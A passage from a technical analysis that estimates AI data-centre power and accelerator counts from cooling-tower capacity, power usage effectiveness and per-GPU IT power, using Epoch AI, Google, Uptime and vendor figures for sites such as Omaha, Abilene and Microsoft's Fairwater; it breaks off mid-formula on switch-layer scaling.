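The two results differ by less than 1%, but the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 °F in the tower. A gallon weighs 8.34 pounds, so 3 gallons a minute is about 1,500 pounds an hour. Cooling a pound of water by 1 °F removes one BTU, so cooling this flow by 10 °F removes 15,000 BTU an hour. The permit confirms the towers' flow but not the temperature drop. If Google designed them for a drop of 12 °F, the same flow would remove 254 MW.

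The tower counts also don't match. NDEE's listed flow is for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would handle half the total flow, which converts to about 106 MW. The model's 210.5 MW is therefore about twice as high as the permit implies if it covers only seven towers, but it agrees with the permit if it covers all 14.

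Other evidence favors 14 towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, or 158 MW for both. A single building with 210.5 MW of cooling should support far more than 79 MW. Cleanview, which also tracks data centers, lists 87 MW for the first building, but doesn't specify whether this is IT or facility power.

The generators' capacity also suggests that each building has less than 210.5 MW of cooling. At full load, the 67 main generators and 14 smaller ones would burn about 2,016 million BTU of fuel an hour, equal to 591 MW of heat. If they convert 35–40% of that heat into electricity, a normal range for large diesel engines, they can supply 207–236 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default for Google, the two buildings would need 190 MW, which leaves a reasonable margin. If each building had 210.5 MW of cooling, the pair would need at least 350 MW, far more than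 the generators could supply.

The description of seven towers therefore looks like a slip, and the model's actual result is probably about 7.5 MW per fan. That still gives 105 MW of cooling for 79 MW of IT power, a ratio of 1.33, which shouldn't exceed the peak PUE of 1.2. One explanation is that each building has a spare tower. The other six would provide 90 MW, or 1.14 times the IT power.

### How accurate the estimates are

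Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its estimates for both near-perfect. At other sites, it compared the model's estimates with another reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. Those estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference.

The model is probably somewhat less accurate at new sites than in this comparison, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data after finding larger errors. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates.

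Epoch AI's broader judgment is more useful for an unfamiliar site. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value is probably between 71 and 140 MW. At 2,093 watts of IT power per GPU, as in the GB200 example, the site would then hold between 34,000 and 67,000 GPUs.

The range can be wider at a single site. Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The report's author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so this comparison isn't an independent test of the model.

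When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the power each chip needs. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* describes this method as more reliable than counting fans but harder to do.

### Where the method fails

Misidentifying the type of cooling can produce an error much larger than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled.

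Applying a cooling tower's capacity per fan to Fairwater's closed-loop system overstates its cooling, because a tower evaporates water, which removes much more heat than the same fan can by blowing air over a closed loop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. Those fans are slightly larger than the ones on Omaha's towers, so at 7.5 MW per Omaha fan, scaled up for the larger area, the calculation would wrongly give about 1.6 GW of cooling.

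Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building, about a quarter of the original result. The record cites satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, but not the cooling model. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the building would need 443 MW of facility power, close to the 450 MW that Lockwood gives for a Microsoft project in the same town. Photographs suggest that this project is Fairwater.

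Estimates for the whole campus have also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, but called this more speculative than its other estimates. Microsoft has since changed its plans, and Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power for 11 buildings. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the town in 2026, about two-thirds more than the first two buildings would need. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figures don't fully agree.

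The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. One such building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI can still recognize the buildings by their shape, and found a site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing it with one it knew in Indiana. But it needs permits, company statements or chip counts to estimate their power. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

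Even a correct power estimate doesn't show what the computers are used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combined land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to study Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. An industry expert later told Epoch AI that one tent-like building wasn't for AI and that five other buildings weren't the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that removing these six buildings cut the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

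### Whether the equipment is running

Cooling units may be in place for months before the chips are, so analysts look for signs of use. In a satellite image, a spinning fan can leave colored streaks because the camera records each color at a slightly different moment.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on such streaks for a site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 water vapor hung over the towers of one building but not over those of another, where a crane was still there, so Epoch AI counted only the first as running. By May the second building also had cars parked in front and streaks on its fans, and Epoch AI added it. None of these signs shows how full a building is. For its chip counts at Horinger, Epoch AI assumes about 76% of the rack space is in use, a rate reported for the wider area.

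Thermal cameras provide more direct evidence. SynMax, a firm that sells monitoring of energy projects, flew a drone over the first two buildings at Abilene. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that all the cooling units on both were warm and calls this "definitive evidence" of AI computing. The images show that heat was leaving the buildings, but not how many megawatts. SynMax's figure of 120 MW per building comes from other reports.

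A data-center building can look complete in satellite images before it is operating. Building permits for Abilene's third and fourth buildings gave March 2026 as their completion date, and both looked complete in an image from March 24. Epoch AI had already dated them as operational from April 1 when Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW was running, which matched the first two buildings alone. Counting all four would have doubled the site's IT power from 206 to 412 MW.

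Epoch AI moved the date to late May, which may still have been too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as showing that the two buildings weren't online in June.

### Reconciling six estimates at Abilene

Epoch AI has six estimates of how much facility power each building at Abilene needs, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others come from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. At 2,930 watts of facility power per GPU, the range is equivalent to 47,000 to 65,000 GPUs per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW rather than the middle of the range because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent.

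The number of chips supports this choice. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 GB200 GPUs, which would need 146.5 MW at 2,930 watts each. The power estimates also suggest that "50,000 GB200s" refers to individual GPUs. If Crusoe had meant modules with two GPUs each, a building would need 293 MW, far above the highest of the six estimates.

The substations' capacity also fits the figure of 147 MW per building. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the campus has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which together could supply 150 MW to each of its eight buildings. This check is weaker, because substations may have spare capacity and the smaller one's rating is unclear. Epoch AI considered the smaller substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but they would need 294 MW. Either the substation's expansion in 2024 raised its capacity above 200 MW, or the site's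 gas turbines had to cover the difference at peak load.

A better test came in September 2026, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is 103 MW each, the same IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Until late October, Epoch AI projected 843 MW for the full campus, according to its *AI data centers updates*. That is about 105 MW per building, 2% above Oracle's figure.

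Abilene is an unusually favorable case because its developer published both the number of chips and the power per building. Oracle's figure confirms only the IT power. Whether each building needs 147 MW depends on how much cooling and electrical losses add to the 103 MW that the computers can draw.

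## From facility power to IT power: power usage effectiveness

Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW for each building at Abilene by the 103 MW that the building's computers can draw gives a peak PUE of 1.43. This doesn't confirm Epoch AI's assumed PUE of 1.4, because calculating a building's power from its chip count and that same assumption also gives 147 MW. Epoch AI's six estimates for a building range from 139 to 190 MW, which would put the peak PUE between 1.35 and 1.84.

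### What fills the gap

PUE equals 1 plus the ratio of a facility's non-IT energy use to its IT energy use, so its lowest possible value is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing comes with another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for everything else, as *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* explains.

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Driving data center PUE, efficiency* lists where the non-IT power goes: compressors, pumps and fans for cooling; losses in the electrical equipment and wiring; and small loads such as lighting.

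At Abilene these items would share 44 MW per building. If cooling takes the usual 60–80% of non-computing power, it needs 26–35 MW, which leaves 9–18 MW for electrical losses and lighting. The uninterruptible power supplies alone would waste about 3–5 MW.

### Why the yearly average is the wrong divisor

Google publishes the PUE of its large sites every quarter. The 2025 figures, in its *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, show how much PUE can change with the weather.

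| Site | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large Google sites | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Storey County, Nevada | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Singapore (first site) | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At a site in the Nevada desert, the PUE was 1.14 over the year but 1.22 in summer, so the overhead per unit of computing was 57% higher then. In Singapore, where the weather hardly changes, the PUE hardly changed either. If the Nevada site had 122 MW of facility power and needed all of it in summer to run 100 MW of computers, an analyst who divided by the yearly PUE would estimate 107 MW of IT power, which is 7% too much. The true error would probably be larger, because the summer figure averages cool nights with hot afternoons.

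Engineers choose cooling and electrical equipment for a "design day", whose temperatures they take from at least 20 years of climate records (Talib 2026, *Assessing data center operating headroom for extreme weather*). *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) also sizes a site's power supply for design conditions, multiplying the maximum IT load by a design PUE and adding a 5% margin. With 100 MW of computers and a design PUE of 1.3, the supply must deliver 136.5 MW, so an analyst would divide the supply capacity by 1.365 to get the IT power.

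Full load raises the total power a site needs but usually lowers its PUE a little, because most cooling and electrical equipment is less efficient at partial load. A half-empty new site can therefore have a higher PUE than it will have when full. In the third quarter of 2008, one new Google site had a PUE of 1.30, the highest in the company. Few servers were running, and technicians at times switched on all the chillers at once to test them. A quarter later, its PUE was 1.14. Google's new sites in London and Mesa, Arizona, started 2026 at 1.26 and 1.22, which may likewise be poor guides to what the sites will need when full. At a mature site, summer heat usually raises PUE more than full load lowers it, so peak PUE tends to exceed the yearly average.

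### Current values

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, conducts the longest-running survey of PUE. The 644 operators who reported a yearly PUE in spring 2026 averaged 1.52 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*). The average was 1.45 for the largest site each respondent's organization runs.

The average of 1.52 weights every site equally, whatever its size. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) weights each site by its capacity and gets 1.36, down from 1.47 in 2023 (Davis, 2024, *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms*). The weighted average is the better guide to a typical megawatt, but few of those megawatts are for AI. Only 24% of the surveyed facilities have 30 MW or more of IT capacity (Uptime Institute, 2026, *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends*), and their most common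 racks average about 11 kilowatts, compared with 130 kilowatts for Nvidia's NVL72.

At the low end, Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, and the US national laboratory NREL has reached 1.036 in its own data center. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) simulated cooling systems instead of asking operators. It estimates that the average PUE in 2024 was 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment and 1.45 for all US data centers.

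| PUE | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | yearly average per site, 2026 | Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.36 | yearly average weighted by capacity, 2026 | Uptime Institute |
| 1.35 | typical rented site with H100 or GB200 GPUs | SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI |
| 1.145 | simulated yearly average, US AI facilities, 2024 | Smith and colleagues |
| 1.09 | yearly average, Google's large sites, 2025 | Google |
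| 1.4 | assumed peak, most AI sites | Epoch AI |
| 1.2 | assumed peak, hyperscalers | Epoch AI |

"Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon. Epoch AI uses the two defaults when it has no better evidence about a site.

Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging SemiAnalysis's 1.35 with an Uptime figure of 1.44. Epoch AI describes the 1.44 as the average for sites of 30 MW or more, but *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) gives it for sites of 20 MW or more. A larger problem is that Epoch AI calls 1.4 a peak PUE, but neither input seems to include an allowance for hot days. The 1.44 is a yearly average, and SemiAnalysis used its 1.35 to calculate the energy used in training, which also calls for an average. This would make 1.4 too low. But the Uptime sample also contains many sites that are older and less efficient than a new AI campus,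 which would make it too high. No public data on peak PUE are good enough to show which error is larger.

One gigawatt of facility power leaves 714 MW for computers at a PUE of 1.4, but 873 MW, or 22% more, at the simulated PUE of 1.145. The lower PUE is probably too optimistic as a divisor because it is a yearly average. A PUE of 1.4 is plausible for a site like Abilene, which has air-cooled chillers and hot Texas summers.

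The default PUE of 1.2 looks too high for some Google sites. Omaha's PUE did not exceed 1.06 in any quarter of 2025. If its peak is 1.1, which is a guess, two buildings with 158 MW of IT power would need 174 MW of facility power instead of the 190 MW that the default implies.

Hyperscalers get low ratios partly because they control both the building and the servers, so they can choose servers that tolerate warmer air and design the cooling to match. A landlord has to provide cooling that suits many different customers. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud division funded, makes this point. Davis adds that cloud companies also rent space from landlords with higher PUEs. An analyst should therefore use 1.2 only for buildings that a hyperscaler designed for itself, not for space it rents.

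### Air, evaporation and liquid

News reports often describe a site as "air-cooled" or "liquid-cooled" without specifying which stage of cooling the term describes. Liquid or air can carry heat away from the chip, and the building can then release that heat outdoors with or without evaporating water. A site with liquid-cooled chips may use no evaporation.

Peak PUE depends most on the outdoor part of the cooling system. A dry cooler blows outside air over a coil, so it can't cool the water below the temperature of that air. Evaporation can cool the water further, to near the "wet-bulb" temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In dry air, this is much lower than the ordinary air temperature. On a hot day a dry cooler has to move far more air, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) notes that fan power typically rises with the cube of fan speed. A fan that spins 25% faster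 draws almost twice the power. If the air is too hot for a dry cooler alone, the site also needs chillers, whose compressors draw even more power.

*Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that evaporative cooling can reduce peak hourly PUE by roughly 10–30% compared with purely dry cooling. Because PUE cannot fall below 1, a 30% cut is possible only at inefficient sites, where the dry-cooled peak is at least 1.43. In the paper's more moderate example, one technology company found that evaporative cooling lowered the peak from 1.35 to 1.10 in a Central European climate. With 1 GW of facility power, the dry-cooled site could run 741 MW of computers, or 354,000 GB200-generation GPUs, while the evaporatively cooled site could run 909 MW, or 434,000 GPUs.

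However, evaporation doesn't always save energy. The pumps that spray the water use constant power, while a dry cooler's fans can slow down in cool weather. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) finds that dry cooling is more efficient in those conditions. A dry-cooled site in a cool climate could therefore have a lower average PUE over the year but a higher peak than an evaporatively cooled site. Ranking sites by their published averages could put them in the wrong order for converting facility power to IT power.

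Liquid cooling lowers PUE indirectly, by reducing the need for chillers. Liquid can carry heat away from the chips at a higher temperature than air, and warm water can release its heat outdoors without a chiller for more of the year. Where chillers are still used, air-cooled and water-cooled models differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two, according to Epoch AI. If cooling accounts for 0.3 of a peak PUE of 1.4, doubling its efficiency would lower the peak PUE to 1.25.

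The term "closed loop" is also a poor guide to peak PUE. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a data center under construction whose owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water. On the hottest days, the data center will still need up to 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling elsewhere in the system.

### How the boundary changes the ratio

An operator can change a site's PUE without changing what its computers do, because the ratio depends on which equipment counts as IT. The fans inside a server draw power through the server, so a rack meter includes them in IT power. A pump that serves the whole building usually counts as cooling.

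In a hypothetical data hall, the chips and other electronics draw 90 MW, the server fans 10 MW, and the building's cooling and electrical equipment 20 MW. The operator then replaces the server fans with liquid cooling, whose pumps count as building equipment.

| Design | IT power | Facility power | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans inside the servers | 100 MW | 120 MW | 1.20 |
| Building pumps that draw 10 MW | 90 MW | 120 MW | 1.33 |
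| Building pumps that draw 3 MW | 90 MW | 113 MW | 1.26 |

With the efficient pumps, the hall needs 7 MW less for the same computing, but its PUE gets worse. Moving power conversion can also worsen PUE. If the original servers lose 4 MW converting alternating current to direct current, and the operator moves that step to a unit outside the racks, IT power falls to 96 MW and PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.25.

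Operators also differ in which energy uses they count when they report PUE. On an older page, *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, Google claimed that its best site could report a PUE below 1.06 under an interpretation common in the industry. In 2011, Google began counting natural gas and the electricity its data-center offices use, which slightly raised its figures.

The choice of boundary does not affect the chip count as long as the PUE and the watts per accelerator use the same one. In the invented hall, an analyst who divides facility power by 1.33 but uses a per-GPU figure that includes server fans would count 10% too few GPUs. An analyst who divides by 1.20 and uses a per-GPU figure without fans would count 11% too many.

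### What an announced gigawatt refers to

A much larger error comes from misreading the announcement. Smith and colleagues note that people use "power capacity" both for the IT load a building can serve and for the grid connection its developer has requested. It can also mean the capacity of the on-site generators, the facility's peak demand, or the load of the servers alone. With the factors from the GB200 example, one gigawatt corresponds to very different numbers of GPUs depending on which meaning applies.

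| What the 1 GW refers to | GPUs |
|---|---|
| On-site generators, built 30–70% larger than demand; peak PUE 1.4 | 201,000–263,000 |
| Grid connection, with 63–100% of it used at peak; peak PUE 1.4 | 215,000–341,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 341,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 398,000 |
| IT power | 478,000 |
| Server power | 545,000 |

The highest count is 2.7 times the lowest. The range for grid connections is the least certain. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average but caution that nobody has documented this well. If a site's average draw is also 60–80% of its own peak, as Epoch AI estimates for AI sites, its peak would be 63–83% of the connection capacity. AI campuses may use more. Abilene's eight buildings would need about 98% of what its two substations can supply.

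Official documents and investor statements use several of these meanings. The 933 MW in the permit application for Google's off-grid Texas campus is generation capacity, and the 300 MW that xAI requested in Memphis is a grid connection. MISO's 1,480 MW of Microsoft load is facility power, because the grid has to power the cooling as well as the computers. Oracle's 618 MW at Abilene is IT power, while CoreWeave's "active power" could be either facility power or IT power.

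A known chip count is the best way to tell whether a reported power figure means IT power or facility power. Crusoe designed the six Abilene buildings for up to 300,000 GPUs. Oracle's 618 MW would support 295,000 GPUs if it is IT power, but only 211,000 if it is facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. When the chip count is unknown, the announced budget is a weaker clue. Epoch AI's cost model comes to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Hardware prices and construction costs vary enough between projects to hide a difference of that size, so a budget alone is rarely enough to tell which is meant.

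When it is unclear whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only the IT equipment, an analyst should report the counts for both cases, because an average would match neither.

### Redundancy

Engineers have standard names for the amount of spare equipment in a data center. An "N+1" design has one more unit than the load requires, and a "2N" design has two complete sets, each able to carry the whole load.

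In a 2N design, two power paths of 100 MW each support only 100 MW of computers, because each path must be able to carry the full load if the other fails. In normal operation each path may carry 50 MW, so neither looks like a spare. An analyst who found both paths in a permit and added their capacities would double their estimate of the number of chips.

Redundant units also let technicians take equipment out of service for maintenance without reducing the site's capacity. Smith and colleagues name redundancy and maintenance as the reasons data centers use only about half of their grid connections.

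Hot weather reduces usable capacity further. Talib explains that dry coolers and air-cooled condensers lose capacity as the outside temperature rises, and that generators do too, because hot air is thinner and cools the engine less well. Suppose a site has seven dry coolers rated at 20 MW each, one of them a spare, and each loses 10% of its capacity on the design day. The ratings total 140 MW, about 30% more than the 108 MW of cooling the site can count on.

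Even the operator may not know the exact cooling margin. Many companies test their cooling equipment in mild weather and extrapolate the results to a heat wave. Dirty coils or aging compressors can also reduce cooling capacity without setting off an alarm.

A new grid connection can take years, so operators are now trying to use more of the capacity they have. One method is to run batteries during the hours of highest demand. With enough batteries, a site's peak facility load could exceed the limit of its grid connection, and an analyst who applied the usual discount for redundancy would then count too few chips.

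## All-in watts per accelerator

To estimate how many accelerators a site has, an analyst divides the site's IT power by the IT power that each accelerator accounts for. In the GB200 example, each accelerator accounted for 2,093 watts, of which 1,200 were the GPU's TDP and 893 went to the equipment around it.

### From the chip to the rack

A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays that link its GPUs. Each compute tray has two boards, and each board carries two GPUs and one CPU. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) estimated that a board would draw 2.7 kilowatts, a compute tray 6.3 kilowatts and the whole rack 123.6 kilowatts. By these estimates, the boards account for 5.4 of each compute tray's 6.3 kilowatts, and the compute trays account for 113.4 of the rack's 123.6 kilowatts.

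| Part of the rack | Calculation | Power | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 × 1,200 W | 86.4 kW | 1,200 W |
| Processors and the rest of the boards | 36 × 300 W | 10.8 kW | 150 W |
| Fans and other parts of the compute trays | 18 × 900 W | 16.2 kW | 225 W |
| Switch trays and power-conversion losses | remainder | 10.2 kW | 142 W |
| Whole rack | | 123.6 kW | 1,717 W |

This estimate gives a server overhead of 1.43 (1,717 ÷ 1,200). Epoch AI instead calculates 1.53 from Nvidia's specifications. That is equivalent to a rack rating of 132 kilowatts, the figure in Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI*, a plan for a GB200 data hall from a maker of power and cooling equipment:

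**132,000 W ÷ 72 GPUs = 1,833 W per GPU**

**1,833 W ÷ 1,200 W = 1.53**

The GB200 example used 1,836 watts only because it started from the rounded factor. The better figure for converting capacity is 132 kilowatts, because builders size the power supply to the rack's official rating, even if its parts add up to less.

### From the rack to the cluster

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a standard unit of eight GB200 racks, with 576 GPUs, that needs 1.2 MW including switches, storage and management machines. The racks alone need 1.056 MW, so the IT overhead factor is 1.2 ÷ 1.056, or 1.14.

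Part of that overhead comes from rounding. Vertiv's plan for the same unit has eight racks at 132 kilowatts and ten others at 12 kilowatts, for a total of 1,176 kilowatts, which Vertiv rounds to 1.2 MW. The unrounded total gives an IT overhead of 1.11 and 2,042 watts per GPU. Vertiv's *Reference Design 020*, which is six times as large, has 48 racks at 130 kilowatts and 48 at 14 kilowatts, which also gives an overhead of 1.11 and exactly 2,000 watts per GPU. *Chart of the Day* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, attributes 55–60% of data-center power use to servers and 3% each to storage and networking, for an IT overhead of 1.10 or 1.11.

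For a cluster of a few thousand GPUs, 1.14 therefore looks slightly high. At 2,042 watts per GPU, 1 GW of IT power would support 490,000 GPUs instead of 478,000, a difference of 2.5%. But very large clusters need more switches per GPU, so 1.14 may suit them better.

### The GPUs' share of facility power

Multiplying the two overheads by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives Epoch AI's total:

**1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44**

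The GPUs' 41% share in the GB200 example is simply 1 ÷ 2.44. The whole gigawatt divides as follows.

| Use | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 410 MW | 41% |
| Rest of the servers | 217 MW | 22% |
| Other IT equipment | 88 MW | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 286 MW | 29% |

An analyst who divided 1 GW by the GPU's TDP alone would get 833,000 GPUs, 2.44 times too many.

The 41% share applies only to the GB200. With the same peak PUE, it would be about 36% for the H100 and 47% for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the generation after Blackwell, at its highest power setting.

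### Watts per accelerator, chip by chip

The table gives the power per accelerator for the main chips in current AI data centers. Figures marked * are inferred, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Accelerator | TDP | Server power | IT power | IT power ÷ TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 8-GPU server | 700 W | 1,275 W | 1,389 W | 1.98 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 1,200 W | 1,833 W | 2,000–2,083 W | 1.67–1.74 |
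| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 1,400 W | 1,972 W | 2,250 W* | 1.61* |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72, efficient setting | 1,800 W | 2,500 W | 2,850 W* | 1.58* |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72, maximum setting | 2,300 W | 3,060–3,150 W | 3,480–3,590 W* | 1.51–1.56* |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 820–990 W* | 940–1,125 W* | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 1,410 W* | 1,410–1,610 W* | – |
| Google TPU | – | – | – | – |
| AMD Instinct | – | – | – | – |

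*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a common server with eight H100s. For a cluster of 20,480 H100s, SemiAnalysis allows 1,389 watts of IT power per GPU. EPRI puts large clusters at around 1,500 watts per H100 but doesn't say whether this is IT or facility power. If it were facility power, SemiAnalysis's figure would imply a peak PUE of 1.08, below even Google's yearly average, so it is more likely a generous estimate of IT power.

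NVIDIA lists the processors and network ports of its GB300 rack but no power rating. Vertiv, a supplier, designed its cooling and power equipment for GB300 racks of up to 142 kilowatts, or 1,972 watts for each of the 72 GPUs.

Rubin has two TDPs because Nvidia offers two default power settings for the same chip, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), which puts the rack at 180 to 220 kilowatts. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allows 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from another manufacturer, 2CRSi, gives roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts or more. The table uses 180 kilowatts for the efficient setting and 220 to 227 for the maximum.

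The IT figures for the GB300 and Rubin assume Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14. Supermicro also offers a unit of 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or 16 racks, in a "5MW power envelope", which is 4,340 watts per GPU. That envelope is 38% larger than the 3.6 MW the racks themselves would need, and switches and storage are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Supermicro's design extends to the cooling towers, so the 5 MW probably includes cooling. If so, dividing a site's IT power by 4,340 watts would undercount its GPUs.

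The Trainium2 figures come from a single site. EPRI lists 400,000 of the chips in the 450 MW first phase of Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, or 1,125 watts each. EPRI's power figures normally include cooling. If this one does, dividing by Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers gives about 940 watts of IT power per chip. If the 450 MW covers only IT equipment, the IT power is the full 1,125 watts per chip.

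*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips needs 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. If the rack draws 132 kilowatts, the Huawei system draws 541 kilowatts, or 1,410 watts per chip. SemiAnalysis's older estimate of 123.6 kilowatts for the rack gives 1,320 watts per chip. The upper IT figure in the table applies if the 541 kilowatts excludes the switches between systems.

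Chip generation affects the estimated number of accelerators more than any uncertainty about overheads does. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of facility power would support about 514,000 H100s, 341,000 GB200-generation GPUs, 318,000 GB300-generation GPUs or 205,000 Rubin GPUs at the maximum setting. Mistaking a Rubin site for a GB200 site would therefore overstate the count by two-thirds. When a company doesn't disclose its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, and assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For example, Epoch AI assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200, the GPU in the GB200.

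### Testing the factor for other companies' chips

For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI multiplies the TDP by 1.74 (1.53 × 1.14) to get the IT power, so it assumes that Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei systems have the same overhead as a GB200 rack.

A direct test needs both the TDP and the system power of such a chip. Without both figures, the best comparison here is how much the ratio varies across Nvidia's systems, from 1.98 for the H100 to between 1.51 and 1.56 for Rubin at its maximum setting. For the H100, a factor of 1.74 would give 1,218 watts, which is less than the server alone needs per GPU, without external switches or storage. Using that factor would overstate the number of H100s at a site by 14% and understate the number of Rubin GPUs by 10–13%.

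The ratio falls because the GPU draws more power with each generation while the rest of the server draws a fairly steady amount. Subtracting TDP from server power leaves 575 watts per GPU for the H100, 633 for the GB200, 572 for the GB300 and 700 to 850 for Rubin, while the GPU's TDP more than tripled from the H100 to Rubin. EPRI wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether later chips would reduce server overhead. The rack ratings now suggest that they do, at least as a share of server power.

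A low-power accelerator in an ordinary air-cooled server may therefore need a factor closer to 2, and a high-power one in a liquid-cooled rack may need 1.5 or 1.6. An analyst who has only the TDP could use 1.74 as a middle value, with an error of about 15% either way. The Trainium2 figures could be used to check this value later. If 1.74 is right for that chip, its TDP should be between 540 and 650 watts.

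### What changes the overhead

The usual H100 server has two CPUs for eight GPUs, while the GB200 has one for every two. Patel and colleagues also describe a board, intended mainly for Meta's recommendation systems, with one CPU per GPU. If each CPU and its share of the board use 300 watts, this design adds 150 watts per GPU compared with the GB200, or 8% of server power.

Adding up the ratings of individual chips can overstate the total, because the chips on some boards share a power limit. Chu and colleagues put that limit at about 4,800 watts for a Rubin board. When each of the two GPUs draws its full 2,300 watts, the processor has 200 watts left, but it can draw more when the GPUs are less busy. Blackwell racks with conventional x86 processors can't share power this way, so Patel and colleagues expected them to have a much higher peak power draw.

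**Copper or optical links.** Inside the GB200 rack, 5,184 copper cables connect the GPUs to the switches. Optical links would need transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and colleagues calculated that the rack would need 648 transceivers at about 30 watts each, or 19.4 kilowatts in total. Nvidia's figure is close, at 20 kilowatts. Adding the transceivers to a 132-kilowatt rack would raise the server overhead from 1.53 to 1.75, so a given amount of power would run 13% fewer GPUs.

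Huawei chose optical links for its system, which uses 6,912 transceivers for 384 chips, or 18 per chip. The chips are spread over 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. A factor derived from Nvidia's copper-linked rack probably understates Huawei's overhead.

Splitting one system between two racks also uses more power. For data centers that couldn't cool 120 kilowatts in one rack, Nvidia offered the GB200 as a pair of racks with 36 GPUs each. The pair needs twice as many switch chips, plus cables between the racks. Patel and colleagues estimate that this adds about 10 kilowatts, or 139 watts per GPU.

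**Cluster size.** Switches have a limited number of ports, so larger clusters need more layers of them. Chu and colleagues give the maximum number of GPUs for switches with *k* ports in *L* layers:

**Maximum GPUs = 2 × (*k* ÷ 2)<sup>*L*</sup>**

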